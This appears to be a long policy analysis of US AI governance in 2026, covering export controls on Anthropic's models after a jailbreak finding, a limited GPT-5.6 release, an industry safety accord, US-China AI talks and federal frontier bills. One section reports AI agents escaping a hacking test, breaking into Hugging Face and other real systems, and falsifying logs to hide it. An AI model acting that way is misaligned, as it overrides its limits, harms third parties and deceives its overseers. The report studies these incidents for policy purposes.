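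If that is right, Chinese intelligence could already get everything the order denied it from a Chinese company. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests covered only what Amazon had found. They do not show how far a determined attacker could have gone with the same weakness.

Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

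Kessler defended the order for BIS before a House committee in July. He declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had phoned the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI, which makes such evaluations. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, Lutnick had judged the safeguards inadequate although his department's testers thought highly of them. CAISI could still have considered the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too large, though S&P Global's account of the hearing does not mention Kessler citing any test results.

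### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He exempted a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 under the original order.

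Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This was consistent with a fear of diversion, because officials knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. The company was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the legal restriction ended.

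Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. The order therefore changed Fable 5's safeguards as well as its availability. Whether the order made the public safer depends on who was right about the original weakness. By Anthropic's account, the classifier mostly blocks routine defensive work.

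The company also made four promises to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and to share its reports on threats before publishing them;
- to set up dedicated teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing;
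- to work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The offer of computing power and dedicated staff goes furthest beyond its earlier agreement. The company had strong reasons to be generous in June. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products.

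Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could learn the method. A jailbreak scores low on the first if weaker models can already do what it enables. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion, so Anthropic had an interest in everyone adopting the scale.

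### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the original letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two powers as that basis. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

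Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, described the method as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The hardest legal question is whether a person who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting people use software over the internet isn't an export if the users receive no source code or other technology. BIS added in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would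 give BIS power over remote access. The vote suggests that the House thought BIS did not already have that power.

The government has two possible replies. First, it could argue that access amounts to a release because users can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

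Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain items, including tools for cyberattacks, and a detailed answer about building such a tool might qualify. But this would justify controlling only those answers, and Lutnick's order would have stopped foreign nationals from asking Fable 5 even for a recipe. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal argument again depends on the disputed facts.

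The order's reach is also hard to justify under section 744.22, which concerns listed countries, because the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. His answer fits section 744.22 better than section 4817, which has its own procedure.

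The government's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein observed that barring those employees might also have kept away researchers the company needed to fix the weakness. The legal basis was much weaker for customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the US government over the order on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a court to stop.

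### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic's shutdown and had shown them what the model could do. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to offer the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

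OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the software behind Chrome and Firefox, Sol found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged Sol below the "critical" hacking level in its safety framework.

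The Information reported that Sam Altman wrote to staff on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The preview began the next day with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg. OpenAI's announcement described the partners as organisations whose participation it had shared with the government, which could mean that officials only received a list. Altman's wording means that officials could refuse a customer, which is more likely because Fortune (2026) also reported that customers needed government clearance first.

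OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It agreed because it thought a limited preview was the quickest way to a broad release.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released all three versions to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the June order, which rules out using its framework as a licence. The further claim that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" is hard to reconcile with officials approving individual customers.

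Officials made their request less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The request closely resembles the phone call to Oxbow, the hypothetical developer, because OpenAI had no legal duty to comply but knew what Commerce could do next.

On the day of the release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). They might have been new safeguards or minor adjustments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was any safer on 9 July than on 26 June. OpenAI also gave its uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so some of the wait might have happened without the request, although Altman told staff that the arrangement was not what the company preferred.

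### How much time the companies lost

Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. The interruptions were substantial compared with that.

| Interruption | Dates in 2026 | Days | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order, from letter to lifting | 12 to 30 June | 18 | 37% |
| Mythos 5, until officials approved the first organisations | 12 to 26 June | 14 | 29% |
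| GPT-5.6, preview only | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | 27% |

A developer earns the most from a new model while it is the best available, and cannot make up lost weeks once a rival's model overtakes it. If a model leads for seven weeks, an 18-day interruption could take up more than a third of that period. This is only a rough guide, because some models lead for much longer and others for much less.

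Neither company gained much on the other. Anthropic lost access to its market for 18 days, while OpenAI waited up to 13 days to release GPT-5.6 to the public. Fable 5 became available again eight days before that release.

The interruptions also affected sales far more than research. Lutnick's letter controlled two finished models, and the White House's request concerned OpenAI's customers. Neither restricted training, and the companies mentioned no pause in training in their announcements about the two episodes. Research at Anthropic probably suffered a little, because its foreign staff could use Opus 4.8 but not the two controlled models for two weeks, and some employees had to work on the new classifier. A permanent control would be more serious. Rozenshtein argues that American developers would then find it very hard to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

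The order also interrupted defensive security work. It was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but for at least two weeks it cut off Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software that those spies could exploit.

### Whether the delay helped Chinese developers

The shutdown had little direct effect on the American lead over China. It lasted eighteen days, about 7% to 15% of a lead of four to eight months, and Anthropic's models then returned. It may even have slowed some Chinese developers slightly, if they were training on answers from those models. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while both Anthropic models were offline, which made it easy to argue that Washington had given China an advantage.

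Lost trust could do more damage. A foreign bank that builds its software on an American model now knows that a letter sent on a Friday evening can cut off its access by the weekend. It would not face that risk with an open-weight model running on its own computers. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and National Law Review advised companies to prepare for controls on other frontier models. Businesses therefore have a reason to keep a substitute ready, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. This long-term risk is plausible, but showing that it happened would require evidence that customers switched in June and stayed away after July.

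### Safety regulation, security policy or ad hoc pressure

The order was closer in purpose to security policy than to safety regulation. Lutnick named two models from one company and justified the order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get them. Safety regulation would have defined an unacceptable danger and applied that definition to every developer.

The order did not settle which models officials should worry about. Hoefer distinguishes between asking whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and restricting any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic relied on the first test when it showed that weaker models matched Amazon's finding. The second test covers far more models, but Hoefer thinks critics underrate it, since no government can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, because officials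 need not know what every other model can do. Commerce issued the order in a private letter, so it never had to choose between the two tests.

The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, whether he had tested other models against them, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing category for newly controlled technology to publish the technical features that concern it, so that developers would know before a launch whether they needed a licence. Anthropic might accept something similar, since it said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that removing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

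The order revived suspicions that the administration was punishing Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive, because OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and still had to hold back its model. Hostility may help explain why Anthropic got a binding order and OpenAI a request, but Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 and the fact that its model was already public may also help explain the difference.

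Competition with China was part of the Trump administration's reason for rejecting a modest constraint and, within weeks, for imposing a severe one. In May, Trump refused to sign a voluntary 90-day review partly because it might slow the United States down against China. In June, his Commerce Secretary cited the risk of foreign spies, including China's, to justify a licence requirement for users everywhere.

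Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That adds a threat that is not in the voluntary framework's text. The threat works even if the legal basis is weak, because a developer that receives such a letter must comply immediately and may wait weeks for a judge.

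## July to December 2026: AI incidents, a voluntary accord and talks with China

In June, federal officials used their powers to decide who could use finished models. The incidents of the following months started while developers were still training and testing models, a stage those powers barely covered.

### Agents that reached real systems

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs or visiting websites, without a person approving each step. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. The nonprofit evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents tried to hide the attack by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack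 on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that the company had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, which is less serious than a breach.

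Congress has passed no law on developers losing control of their agents. The nearest general law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The agents had no authorisation at Hugging Face or at the three organisations in Anthropic's case. But prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company intended the access, and neither developer appears to have wanted its agents to leave the tests. The act is stricter about non-public government computers, where entry alone is an offence, but it still requires intent. The Australian breach was mainly a matter for Australian law.

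The powers officials had relied on in June were even less suitable. The June framework lets a developer invite the government to test a model before release, but it does not cover what the developer does with the model in its own data centres. An export order would have had little effect on OpenAI's experimental models because they had no customers to cut off.

No federal rule clearly required either company to tell the government what had happened. Biden's reporting duty might have revealed the Hugging Face attack as a red-team test result, but the 2024 proposal would have required only quarterly reports. That left the FTC, which can act if a company misleads its customers about its safeguards.

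### Calls from the industry to slow down

In July, employees in the AI industry published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination among companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries.

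Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to pace development, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that companies did not need to slow down together, though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

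A company can take Amodei's first step without anyone's permission. The second is harder because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which the FTC helps to enforce. A federal rule on pace would largely avoid that problem, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before Amodei's essay. Smaller companies had some reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown would hurt the leading companies least. But two of Amodei's three steps needed help from Washington that Trump was not willing to give.

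### The President's answer

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Hindustan Times reported that he blamed the concerns on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". As in May, he argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

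Trump's administration did seek commitments from AI companies, and on 29 September he and executives from six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

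Each company made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The companies did not agree on dates for them until they met administration officials on 3 December, a meeting described in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Undertaking | Date agreed in December |
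|---|---|
| Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
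| Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive the auditor's reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first undertaking addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face more directly than any earlier federal measure, because it covers models in training and mentions hacking. But none of the four undertakings mentions protecting model weights from theft, which companies promised to do in their 2023 commitments under Biden. The auditor reports to the company's board, and a bad report does not require the company to delay a release or stop a training run.

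*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. The accord also names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

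The accord might still have some indirect legal force. If a company says publicly that an independent auditor checks its controls but never hires one, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. California could do the same under SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both would find it much harder to punish a company for hiring a weak auditor.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the White House had reversed direction since the June order, moving towards what Trump called "self-policing". The change is smaller than this suggests, since the June framework was also voluntary. The main difference is that government experts test models under the June framework, while each company chooses and pays its own auditor under the accord.

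### Whether any signatory changed its practice

There is little sign that the accord had changed any company's practice by early December, four weeks before its first deadlines. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's halted evaluations came before the signing. Both companies had also promised, 17 days before the signing, to admit outside evaluators, so if they hire auditors in December, the accord may not be the reason.

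The accord could make more difference at the other companies. xAI was late with its safety documents in 2025 and never joined the 2023 commitments, so an outside auditor would be a real change for it. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028, but a company that keeps its promise will have an auditor a year earlier. Outsiders should be able to check fairly easily whether each company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is any good.

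### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

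The Force has no known power over developers. El Cronista found nothing in the first announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the Force would examine existing law and what Congress could do, and pointed to how financial regulators had worked out risk models with banks. The comparison is limited because those regulators can order a bank to change its conduct, a power Clayton does not have over OpenAI.

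Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force had adopted a charter by mid-October. Crowell & Moring noted reports that the Force would also write a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its most concrete result by early December was the list of dates for the accord. In the same statement, the White House said recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

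### CAISI under its third name

CAISI was renamed CAISSI, its third name, but gained no new powers. The order that renamed it, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, also gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, according to Business Standard. That definition could matter more than the new name if a later law used it.

The centre's leadership changed more than its mission did. The White House forced out the centre's new head in April, and Chris Fall took over but resigned three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, has been acting director since.

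Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it in the spring. By October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials work in the White House and report to the two men. In November Trump replaced the cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

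The Associated Press reports that critics of the move fear the White House could alter or mute test results to please the industry, while others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If Lutnick had been required to consult the testers before his export order, he might have had to explain why he disagreed with them about Anthropic's safeguards. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the White House is listening to the testers or overruling them.

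### The FTC inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC inquiry is potentially the strongest federal response. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, and its settlements often bind a company's practices for 20 years. An order requiring OpenAI to isolate its test environments would be enforceable in court, unlike the accord. No public evidence so far links the inquiry to a change in how any developer trains or tests models.

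Ferguson's two jobs also have competing aims. As chairman of the FTC, he oversees an investigation of companies that the Force, which he helps lead, is supposed to help keep ahead of the rest of the world. He could still bring a case, but a settlement that delayed an American model would put the two jobs in direct conflict.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Supporters of the race argument assume that China would not match American restraint. The 2026 talks between the two governments are a limited test of a weaker claim, that rivals cannot cooperate on AI safety at all.

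Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said then that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that China's commerce ministry counts a session during the September trade talks as the first dialogue. At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

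ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in" November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

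Neither side explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no start date and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

In a speech before Trump's November trip to China, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is not clear whether officials also held the separate session promised for November.

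At the wider Asia-Pacific meeting on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But a day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without giving details. The two positions are compatible if he will accept limits he negotiates with Xi but not limits set by an international body.

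Bessent described a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend Xi and Biden's 2024 agreement on the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Bessent did not say how either side would verify it.

### How much the talks show

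Chris McGuire, who had criticised the weak enforcement of chip controls, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he said talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Supporters of the channel have a modest use in mind, which is for each government to warn the other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Each government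 could want such warnings without trusting the other very much, and could give them without losing any of its lead.

The United States and China reached these agreements despite their rivalry. The Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the leaders still met warmly and pledged more cooperation on AI, although they announced no breakthrough. The talks show that competition does not rule out all cooperation. They are much weaker evidence on whether China would slow down if the United States did, because nothing agreed so far limits how either country trains or releases models.

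The Hugging Face attack illustrates a more practical obstacle. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI did not identify them as its own until a week after the attack ended, and even then no federal rule clearly required it to tell the government. Triolo similarly said that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States could do that without waiting for China or delaying any releases.

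Joint guardrails on testing or release would be harder to arrange, because each government would want evidence that the other's developers were complying. China's government can already stop its companies from offering a model to the public. Trump would have to show Xi that he could hold American developers to a common rule, but the accord he signed with them in September gives him no legal means to do so.

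## Congress since 2024: overriding state law and regulating frontier developers

The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force because Congress has passed no law on frontier models for officials to enforce. Since 2024, members have tried both to regulate AI developers and to stop the states from doing so, but neither effort had produced a statute by early December 2026.

### From a roadmap to a moratorium

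In May 2024 four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy after nine private forums with executives, researchers and advocacy groups. Most specifically, they requested at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI, a figure from the 2021 commission that had warned of China overtaking the United States. They also asked Senate committees to consider rules for dangerous models based on what a model can do, but drafted none themselves.

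Committees approved several AI bills that summer, but none that would have bound frontier developers became law. One came from John Thune, a Republican who now leads the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the two were working on a successor but had not released its text.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill that could not be filibustered in the Senate. Such bills can include only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. The House version would have made the later frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois unenforceable until 2035.

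On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote suggests. A compromise on a shorter moratorium had collapsed the day before, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. But 17 Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium, so it had divided the president's party.

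### What Executive Order 14365 could do

After congressional leaders dropped a second attempt to override state AI laws from that year's defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks.

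An executive order cannot itself void a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but not a president's instructions to his officials. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. No federal statute covers frontier safety, so SB 53 has little to conflict with, and the government would have to rely on constitutional arguments, for example that the law unduly burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak.

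Federal agencies can override state law through regulation, but only where Congress has given them that power. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument is strong against a policy statement because such a statement sets out how the agency interprets existing law and does not create new law.

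Under the funding condition, a state that loses its broadband money still keeps its AI law, but legislators might decide the law isn't worth losing the money. States could also challenge the condition in court by arguing that Congress never attached it to the grants.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules, which only a statute could reliably override. EPIC called the request "light on protection", while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the White House's urgency about American leadership.

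CCIA argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers all kinds of AI regulation, so it does not indicate the cost of a frontier safety law that applies to a few companies.

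### Which states retreated

Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing a law while it was being challenged in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. But Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump's order, because many of its own politicians had doubts about it. The act also dealt mainly with automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, so its repeal barely changed how anyone trains or releases a frontier model.

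Utah's HB 286 would have applied to frontier developers, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California. It would have required the largest companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the state senate.

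The letter plausibly caused the bill to fail, although a bill can also fail in its second chamber for other reasons. Its failure changed little for the largest developers, because California already required most of the same things of them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

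Other states went ahead with their AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one despite CCIA's request for a veto, and New York, Illinois and California all finished or extended their frontier laws after the order. Lawyers also continue to treat these laws as binding. National Law Review advised companies in November not to pause compliance work in the hope that the federal government would override the states.

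### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill combines new duties for developers with limits on state law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a first version in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act. It would have restricted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the restriction and warned that companies would use it to challenge state measures in court.

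Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for companies that earn and spend more. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

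| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
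| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company moves up a tier only if it passes both financial tests, so a start-up that had spent $8 billion on training but sold almost nothing would not need a safety framework, however dangerous its models were.

Commerce could raise the compute thresholds but not lower them, which only partly answers the objection that compute is a poor guide to danger. Officials could exempt models that had become ordinary, but could not add a dangerous model built with less compute.

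The bill goes further than California's SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves what their frameworks contain. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

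The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including any loss of control of a frontier model, while SB 53 counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. If OpenAI's experimental models exceeded the compute threshold, the bill would have required the company to report the Hugging Face attack to the government.

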